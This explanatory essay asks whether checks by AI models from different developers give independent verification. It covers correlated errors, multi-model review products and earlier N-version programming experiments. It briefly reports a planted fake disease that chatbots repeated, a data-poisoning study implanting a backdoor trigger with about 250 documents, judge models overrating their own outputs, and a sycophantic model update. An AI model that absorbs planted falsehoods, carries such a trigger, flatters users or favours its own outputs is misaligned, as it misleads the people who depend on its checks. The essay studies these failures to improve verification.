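# Do checks by AI models from different developers restore independent verification?

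## What makes one AI check independent of another?

Independent verification means that a second party checks a claim without relying on the first party's work. Newspapers, scientific journals and government agencies use it to catch errors before publication or approval, and have begun to hand some of this checking to AI models. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. If every institution uses the same model, that model's mistakes pass every check. One proposed remedy is to require checks by models from different developers, or by models that anyone can download and run. This can work only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

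All three kinds of institution already use AI. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 fact-checking organisations and found that 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and 77.4% used them for research or gathering information. The publisher Frontiers reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of peer reviewers use AI tools. The US Food and Drug Administration says it uses an AI assistant called Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to choose inspection targets.

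Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Early in 2024 they published two blog posts and two research preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. At least one of the preprints stated that the whole paper was made up. A newsroom, a medical journal and a drug regulator might all encounter the claim that blue light causes bixonimania.

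Suppose the newsroom, the journal and the regulator all ask the same AI model whether bixonimania is real. If that model has picked up the false claim, the newsroom prints it, the journal lets a citation stand and the regulator accepts it as background to an application. The three approvals look like independent checks, but a single mistake produced all of them. Now suppose the three institutions use models from different developers. If only one model has picked up the claim, the answers differ, and anyone who compares them has a reason to go back to the source. If all three have picked it up, the false claim still passes and appears better verified than before.

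Something close to this happened in April 2024 with bixonimania, a made-up disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers were responses to questions about symptoms that didn't mention the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that a peer-reviewed journal article then cited the fake work, and she thinks the citation made the condition look more real to the chatbots.

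One planted falsehood shows that a few web pages can produce a shared error, but not how common such errors are. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that developers use as training text. Live web search is also a likely route for at least some of the products, because only a few months separated the posts from the answers. Either way, competing companies' products took the claim from the same pages.

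### Developers, models and products

A *developer* is the organisation that trains and releases a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. The developer first gathers and cleans a very large collection of examples from across the internet. In *pretraining*, the model processes this material, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights or parameters, whenever its output is wrong. For a language model, the output is usually a guess at the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained for a particular task.

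In *post-training*, the developer tunes the base model for use. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic tests of whether an answer is correct. Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called *distillation*. None of these steps gives a developer an exclusive source of facts about the world. Two companies that never communicate can still pretrain on the same web pages and tune on similar feedback.

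A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. An *open-weight* model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, though its developer may keep the training data secret. A *closed* model is available only through services run by its developer or the developer's partners.

A product's name does not always identify the model it runs on. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the three products that repeated the bixonimania claim ran on models from only two developers. The FDA switched its assistant Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini without changing the assistant's name, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). Since May 2026, Elsa has drawn directly on data from more than 40 formerly separate agency systems, and Athni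 warns that an error in retrieval or synthesis can now spread through the review pipeline instead of affecting a single query. An institution that wants a second developer's opinion therefore has to find out which model each of its tools runs on, and check again after every upgrade.

### How a check ends

A *checker* is a model asked to judge whether a claim, or another model's output, is correct. It accepts or rejects what it checks, and real tools often add a score. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes a tool at the German magazine Der Spiegel that tests each factual statement in a text against web searches and a language model's knowledge, then assigns a confidence score. Human fact-checkers investigate the statements that score low.

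With two checkers, disagreement can replace the low score as the sign of a possible error. If one accepts a claim and the other rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can investigate. If both reject a false claim, the check has worked. The danger is *false agreement*, in which both accept the same false claim. Nothing prompts a person to investigate, because the result looks the same as two correct verdicts on a true claim.

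A *multi-vendor ensemble* is a group of two or more models from different developers whose verdicts are compared or combined. A *panel* is a multi-vendor ensemble that decides by majority vote.

### Separate owners and separate errors

In engineering, "independent" has long described the people who do the checking. The US National Academies describe a software verification team's independence as freedom to work without interference or restraint, and NASA distinguishes technical, managerial and cost independence. These requirements reflect a sensible worry that a project manager with a deadline will pressure the testers. NASA also expects an outside team to bring new tools and perspectives that help it find problems the first team missed.

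Buying a check from a second developer provides much of the organisational separation, because the first developer does not control the second developer's model and cannot quietly adjust it to approve the first developer's outputs. Whether the second model also brings a new perspective is a separate empirical question.

Two AI checkers are independent in the relevant sense if they have *independent errors*. On a set of false claims, this means that knowing one checker accepted a claim does not change the chance that the other accepted it. Checkers from different companies can fail this test, since two companies may sell products built on the same open-weight model and share nearly all of its mistakes. A single developer could also, in principle, train two models whose mistakes rarely coincide.

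Voting theory distinguishes causal independence from statistical independence. Votes are causally independent when no voter influences another, as in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why such votes can still be statistically dependent. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors go wrong together, so one juror's error is a sign that the others have probably erred too. Common causes of this kind include shared evidence, language, concepts and methods. Bixonimania fits this pattern closely, with the fake preprints as the lying witness.

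Independence also differs from accuracy. Two checkers that each accept 5% of false claims may accept the same 5% or an entirely different 5%, and their accuracy scores would be the same either way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different developers that were each right 91–93% of the time. The models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

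### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Three numbers fix the rate of false agreement exactly. Two of them are p₁ and p₂, the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. The third is the *error correlation* ρ, which measures how far the checkers err on the same items, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relation as follows:

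FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The derivation takes two lines. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate FA, and the definition of covariance gives

Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂.

Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so

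Cov(E₁, E₂) = ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Setting the two expressions equal and moving p₁p₂ across gives the identity. Its first term is the overlap expected by chance, and its second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes.

The error rates alone also limit FA. Any false claim that both checkers accept is one that the better checker accepts, so FA is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. It is at least zero, or at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 when the two rates add up to more than 1.

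Gorbett and colleagues consider one checker that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.300 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the stronger one accepts. This is ten times the rate for independent errors, even though each checker's accuracy is unchanged.

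The ceiling corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.69. When two checkers have different error rates, ρ cannot reach 1, because the weaker checker must make some errors that the stronger one does not. A reported correlation of 0.6 can therefore mean that the weaker checker also makes almost all of the stronger one's errors, so Gorbett and colleagues also report ρ as a fraction of its highest possible value.

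The correlation is specific to a pair of checkers and a set of claims, so it may change with the subject. Two models could make unrelated errors in arithmetic but identical errors about a fictitious skin disease described on a few web pages. The rates p₁ and p₂ cover only false claims. A checker that rejects everything never takes part in a false agreement, but it is useless because it also rejects every true claim.

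### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose an institution runs 10,000 claims past the same two checkers. Half of the claims are false and, for simplicity, neither checker ever rejects a true one. Both checkers then accept all 5,000 true claims, and the number of false claims they both accept depends on the correlation.

| Error correlation ρ | False claims that both accept | False claims on which they disagree | Odds that a jointly accepted claim is true |
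|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (0.5%) | 700 (14%) | 200 to 1 |
| 0.3 | about 123 (2.5%) | about 504 (10%) | about 41 to 1 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 250 (5%) | 250 (5%) | 20 to 1 |

The better checker working alone would also accept 250 false claims, which gives the same odds of 20 to 1. At the maximum correlation, the institution therefore learns nothing from the second checker's agreement. At a correlation of 0.3, the second check still roughly doubles the odds, but someone who assumed independence would overstate them by a factor of about five. The second checker's disagreement exposes 90% of the better checker's errors at zero correlation, about half of them at 0.3 and none at the maximum.

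Two checkers disagree less often as their errors overlap more, so an editor who judged pairs by how often their verdicts matched would rate the most redundant pair as the most dependable. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind does not solve this, because a panel that is unanimously wrong looks just like one that is unanimously right, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. To measure how correlated the checkers' errors are, someone has to establish by other means which claims in a sample are false, then count how often the checkers accepted the same false claims.

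A low correlation does not always make up for a high error rate, however. Suppose an institution already uses the checker with a 5% error rate and wants to add a second. A partner with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.3 gives false agreement on 1.7% of false claims. A partner with a correlation of only 0.1 but an error rate of 20% gives 1.9%. The more independent model is the worse choice here because it makes more errors, and enough of them coincide with the first checker's by chance to outweigh the lower correlation.

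The same two conditions apply to majority votes. Adding voters makes a majority more reliable only if the voters are right more often than chance and their errors are sufficiently independent. For three voters who are each right 90% of the time, the formula in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives the majority an accuracy of 97.2% if their errors are unrelated and 90%, the same as one voter, if their errors are identical.

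## What do proposals for multi-developer checking require, and which failures do they address?

A rule that requires a check by a second developer's model must also specify what effect that model's verdict has. Some existing proposals and products let the first model overrule the second, while others let a single objection block a claim.

| Form | What goes in | Who decides | What happens on disagreement |
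|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | A draft, plan or piece of code by another developer's model | One of the two models | That model revises the work or leaves it alone |
| Majority panel | The same item, sent separately to three or more models | The majority, or the average score | The minority loses |
| Unanimity | The same item, sent separately to every member | Every member has a veto | The item fails, and may go to a person |
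| Escalation | The same item, sent separately to two or more models | The models if they agree, otherwise a person | A person investigates |
| Required open-weight checker | The item, sent to at least one open-weight model | Whoever decides under the rule it joins | The same as under that rule |

### Second opinions in products

GitHub (2026) pairs OpenAI's GPT models with Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot CLI, an assistant that writes and edits code from the command line. After the user's chosen model drafts a plan, makes a complex change or writes tests, a review agent called Rubber Duck can send it a short list of concerns. Rubber Duck uses a GPT model when the chosen model is Claude and, since May 2026, a Claude model when the chosen model is GPT. The chosen model evaluates the criticism, revises its work and shows the user what changed, but Rubber Duck cannot block the work.

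On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects, GitHub found that adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case the reviewer found a loop that overwrote its own result, which would have dropped three of four filter categories from every search without raising an error. However, GitHub compared the pair with Claude models working alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using another developer's model rather than from having any reviewer. Measuring that would require a comparison with a second Claude model as reviewer.

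Microsoft gives the reviewer more power. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand, describes Critique, a feature of the company's research assistant. GPT drafts a report, then Claude, a model from a different developer, checks its sources, completeness and citations and produces an improved version. The user receives a report in which Claude has already settled any differences.

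The other feature, Council, keeps those differences visible. GPT and Claude each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. Microsoft then leaves the user to compare the reports and choose between them. This is close to escalation, except that the user sees every case, not just the disputed ones.

### Panels and unanimous committees

The majority panel comes from model evaluation, where researchers have more answers to grade than people can read. By 2024 many used a single large model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4, as the judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using three smaller models from different developers instead: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged an answer separately. The panel decided right-or-wrong questions by majority vote but averaged ratings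 from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale.

The Cohere team found that the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of single-step questions, at about a seventh of the price. But the judges had a human-written reference answer to each question, which a newsroom checking a new claim would not have, so they mostly had to decide whether two texts matched. The choice of prompt also explains part of the result. On one of the sets, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement with people from 0.627 to 0.725, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The panel scored 0.763.

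Medical researchers have since used the method with larger models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records, which required more than 10,000 scores. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each output with its source hidden, and the researchers averaged the results. The three judges agreed so closely that a median had no clear advantage over a mean. Shared leniency could produce the same close agreement, so the researchers also compared the judges' scores with 300 scores from panels of medical experts. The judges were consistently stricter than the experts, and the researchers calibrated the judges' scores to correct for this.

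A majority vote is a poor fit where accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, therefore required unanimity from committees of open-weight models that checked database queries written by AI. A query passed only if every member called it correct, and rejected queries went to human review. They ran each query on ten test databases to check whether it was correct. They formed every possible committee from the six models that were best at writing such queries, and found that small unanimous committees could cut false acceptances while still passing many good queries. Results depended heavily on which models were on the committee. Two of the five strongest models came from OpenAI and two from Google, so the models on a committee did not always come from several developers.

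To see the drawback of requiring unanimity, suppose three checkers each accept 10% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones.

| Rule | False claims accepted, unrelated errors | True claims not accepted, unrelated errors | Both figures, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10% |

If the three models' errors are unrelated, requiring all three to approve a claim lets through far fewer false claims than a majority vote, but it also holds back more than a quarter of the true ones. The two rules give the same result if the models make identical errors, because the models then always agree.

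### Disagreement and human review

An escalation rule accepts what all the checkers accept, rejects what they all reject and sends the rest to a person. In the example above, if the checkers' errors were unrelated, the checkers would disagree on 27% of true claims and 27% of false claims, and an institution would have to pay people to investigate all of these. If the errors were identical, the checkers would never disagree, so no claims would go to a person and 10% of false claims would pass.

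*Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when a case is ambiguous or new. An institution could act on this by sending people a random sample of unanimous verdicts along with the disputed ones. *Scaling Sameness* also recommends combining human review and rule-based checks with AI judges that have "meaningfully different training lineages", which is a stricter standard than requiring different developers.

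### Required open-weight checkers

A requirement to include an open-weight checker would specify a kind of model rather than a way of voting. Its main attraction is that an institution can store a copy of the model, rerun an old check years later and let outsiders repeat it. Ullah and Serwadda chose open-weight models for their committees partly so that others could replicate the work. The requirement seems to have no prominent sponsor among public bodies or large companies, and being able to download a model does not ensure that its errors differ from those of other checkers.

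### Businesses have moved ahead of the law

No known law or official guidance requires a check by a second developer's model. The nearest rules cover checks by people or dependence on suppliers. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the EU's AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to assess the risk of depending on one technology supplier. It allows but does not require them to plan for several suppliers, and its purpose is to keep services running, not to catch errors.

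Some businesses check one AI with another anyway. In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reported in November on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Cross-checking is an understandable response, but it need not involve two developers, as the case of Copilot and ChatGPT shows.

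### Failures that one developer's models do not share with another's

Two checkers that make many of the same factual errors can still differ in other ways that matter to an institution. Some of the best reasons for using models from several developers concern bias, reliability and security.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. Verga and colleagues found signs of it in 2024. As a judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the models tested, although human voters had ranked that version fourth. On one set of multi-step questions, every model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used expert ratings to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. It found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs and those of other models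 in the same family.

A model is therefore a poor choice for checking work written by a model from the same developer. The remedy only requires a checker from a different developer. It does not help with text written by people, and it is hard to apply when nobody knows which model wrote a text.

The problem can return when these systems are evaluated. In Microsoft's evaluation, Critique scored 7 points higher than a rival system running on Claude Opus 4.6, but the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and GPT also drafts Critique's reports. gauravanand notes that GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges in the benchmark's original paper, but a strict judge can still favour models from its own family. Repeating the comparison with judges from other developers would make it more convincing.

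Developers also differ in political slant and in what they censor. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The Center belongs to a rival government, so the test is worth repeating elsewhere. Still, a newsroom checking a claim about Taiwan has good reason to consult models whose developers answer to different governments. Two developers under the same government would give less protection. The newsroom would also have to decide how to count a refusal to answer. If it requires unanimity, a refusal can block a true claim, and if it uses a majority vote among three models, a refusal can leave a tie.

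Updates can change a checker without any decision by the institution that uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. A checker that becomes more agreeable may accept more false claims. Faults in the systems that run a model can also affect its checking. Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. Two developers are unlikely to introduce the same fault on the same day, so a sudden rise in disagreement between their models would give an institution an early warning. A reviewing service can also change the models being compared, as GitHub did in May 2026 when it upgraded the GPT reviewer for Claude sessions. Anyone tracking disagreement would need to record the model version behind every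 verdict.

The simplest argument for using models from several developers is that it protects against outages. OpenAI's services failed for many users over much of 10 June 2025, and an institution with a second supplier could have carried on. But requiring every model to take part in a check makes interruptions more likely. If a rule requires three models and each is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all three are available only 97% of the time. An institution that falls back on one model during an outage can keep working, but it loses the cross-check. Different developers can also depend on the same infrastructure. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

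Checking with models from separate developers offers strong protection against tampering inside one company. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Such a change at xAI could not have altered a model run by Google or Anthropic.

Tampering with training data is harder to contain, because if an attacker puts planted documents on the open web, several developers may collect them, as happened with the bixonimania preprints. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. The largest model they tested was much smaller than leading commercial models.

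### Does the defence of algorithmic monoculture apply to verification?

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many institutions make decisions with the same algorithm. Critics compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the objections to monoculture are weaker than this comparison suggests. They write mainly about decisions that allocate scarce things, especially jobs, so their argument needs testing before anyone applies it to checking claims.

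The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that it will reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. If the firms rank them identically, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and one person remains jobless. Different rankings may change who that is, but one person still remains jobless. Hedden and Raghavan also don't think it matters much whether more people pass an early screen, unless this changes who gets hired.

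This reply does not apply to verification. Accepting one claim doesn't prevent an institution from accepting another, so every institution can accept the same falsehood or reject the same true but surprising finding. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a similar exception for film awards, because every jury can choose the same actor. They also leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because decisions there have a different structure. In verification, the institution also wants the verdict itself, and no later round of hiring corrects a wrong one.

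Using different checkers can also make a false paper more likely to be published. Suppose an author sends a false paper to ten journals, and each journal's checker accepts 5% of false papers. If all ten use the same checker and it always gives the same verdict, the chance that at least one journal's checker accepts the paper is 5%. If they use ten checkers with unrelated errors, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Hedden and Raghavan cite a comparable result for jobs, where sending out more applications helps a candidate more when firms use different algorithms. Using different developers' models at different journals therefore protects readers only if someone compares several verdicts on the same paper before publication.

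Hedden and Raghavan discuss the worry that one shared algorithm gives everyone a single target to game. A job applicant, for example, can learn to score well on it without becoming a better worker. They suggest combining several algorithms into one score, so that a trick that works on one has less effect. The danger is at least as great in verification, because a propagandist with access to the only checker can reword a falsehood until it passes. If a committee of checkers must approve a claim unanimously, the propagandist has to get the falsehood past every member, which is harder unless the same wording works on all of them.

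Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of each person's quality. Firms made better hires when each had its own estimates than when all shared a single set of equal accuracy. They hired best when every firm used the average of all the separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan call this arrangement an "ensemble monoculture" and use it to defend monoculture, because every firm relies on the same combined algorithm. A multi-developer panel shared by many institutions would have the same structure, so on this point their defence of monoculture also supports multi-developer checking.

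The simulated estimates had unrelated errors, though, and Hedden and Raghavan find that assumption implausible for real algorithms, which often learn from overlapping data. More correlation between errors would shrink both the advantage of separate estimates and the advantage of averaging them.

They also expect competition to limit the harm, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This incentive is weaker for checking. A journal that pays for an extra check bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to readers and other journals. A journal can profit from a reputation for accuracy, but readers may take years to notice which journals deserve one. If journals spend too little on checks as a result, the case for regulatory intervention is stronger in verification than in hiring.

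*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that screened applicants with online games and models from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, which did not all share one screening system, rejections were close to the rate expected from independent decisions.

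These results do not contradict Hedden and Raghavan, who ask how many people end up without a job. Bommasani and colleagues counted screening recommendations and had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Some of the applicants every model rejected may have been unsuited to all the positions. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so repeated rejections had a common input.

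Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies monitor how common algorithmic monoculture is, and that policymakers consider how much shared dependence to tolerate. As a further reason, they note that an outage at one supplier could delay hiring at thousands of employers. They do not propose a minimum number of suppliers. They warn that measures of market concentration would miss part of the problem, because different companies' models can reject the same people, especially if the models share training data, a design or an underlying base model.

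## What did earlier experiments with separately written software show?

In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, developed a similar remedy for software, called *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one written specification of what it must do. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a vote decides the output. Chen and Avizienis expected that programmers who never communicated would rarely make the same mistake.

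If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs for trains and aircraft. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. The Airbus A310's flap controls disconnected when their two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement protects against a mistake that both programs make.

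### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar data for fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not each other.

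Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

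The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated how often two or more versions should fail together by chance:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

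If the versions had failed independently, their published failure rates would have led to about 126 coincident failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Programmers at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all 323 as well. Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the specification required. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees.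 Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offered is that ordinary testing catches a programmer's individual slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, the faults that survive testing are the ones most likely to occur in more than one program.

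### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that the experiment's results reflected its methods more than N-version programming itself. They called the experiment a "casual programming process" carried out by a class of students, with too little testing and no proper rules for keeping the programmers apart. They also pointed to a later UCLA study, in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

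In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA study had not measured how often its programs failed together. The UCLA study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. As for isolation, some students in the 1986 experiment had worked 3,000 miles apart.

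The best evidence in the reply came from a NASA experiment with 20 versions written at four universities. The teams used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The researchers also rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently. This makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless programming, although both experiments used students and fairly small programs. The wider argument about how much N-version programming helps lasted longer. In 2005 Lyu, another of the critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

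In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions removed most failures. A majority of the three failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

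For the most critical systems, the optimistic assumption that separately written programs fail independently may be impossible to check. US aviation rules are usually read as allowing about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability.

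### Why programs fail together when their authors never meet

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams had no contact and no common education.

Imagine all the versions that programmers might write from a specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version chosen at random from this population fails on input x. If two teams work separately, their versions are two independent draws. On any particular input x, the chance that both fail is therefore

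θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

In use, the input varies too. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the overall chance that both versions fail:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over inputs, and the second step follows from the definition of variance. A single version fails with probability E[θ], so two versions would fail together with probability E[θ]² if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so separately written versions fail together more often than independent ones whenever inputs differ in difficulty.

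For example, suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. A single version then fails on

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9% of inputs.

Independence would imply that two versions both fail on 0.059², or about 0.35%. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, or about 2.5%.

This is about seven times the rate expected if the versions failed independently, because a failure makes it more likely that the input is one of the hard ones. If the first version fails, that likelihood is 85%, and the chance that the second version also fails rises from 5.9% to about 43%.

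The same calculation applies to AI checkers. Let the inputs be false claims, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen available checker accepts claim x. With the numbers in this example, two checkers chosen separately would have an error correlation ρ of about 0.39, even if neither developer had copied from the other. A false claim that most models accept, such as bixonimania in 2024, is a hard input in this sense.

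Adding more versions to the vote does little to reduce failures on the hard inputs. In the example, a majority of three versions still fails on about 5.0% of inputs, because on the hard tenth each version is wrong half the time, and so is the majority. If θ on those inputs were 0.6 instead, a single version would fail on 6.9% of all inputs and a majority of a very large number of versions on nearly 10%, since most versions would be wrong on every hard input. Eckhardt and Lee found cases in which reliability improves up to a certain number of versions and then gets worse.

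Their result describes the average over many pairs, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Two versions might happen to fail on entirely different inputs. An engineer has to test the pair to find out, because knowing that the versions were written separately is not enough.

### Choosing methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The chance that both versions fail becomes

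P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see this with the earlier numbers, suppose that each method still fails half the time on 10% of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest, but that the two hard sets do not overlap. On each hard set, one method fails with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.01. On the remaining 80% of inputs, both fail with probability 0.01. The rate of joint failure is

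0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%.

| Relation between the two versions | Each version fails on | Both fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Same hard inputs | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Independent failures | 5.9% | 0.35% |
| Separate hard inputs | 5.9% | 0.11% |

This is the argument for *forced diversity*, in which a manager requires the teams to use different methods instead of leaving differences between their programs to chance. The methods can differ in programming language, testing procedure or tools. Airbus used forced diversity for the A320's flight-control software, and researchers have since tried to apply the same principle to training AI models.

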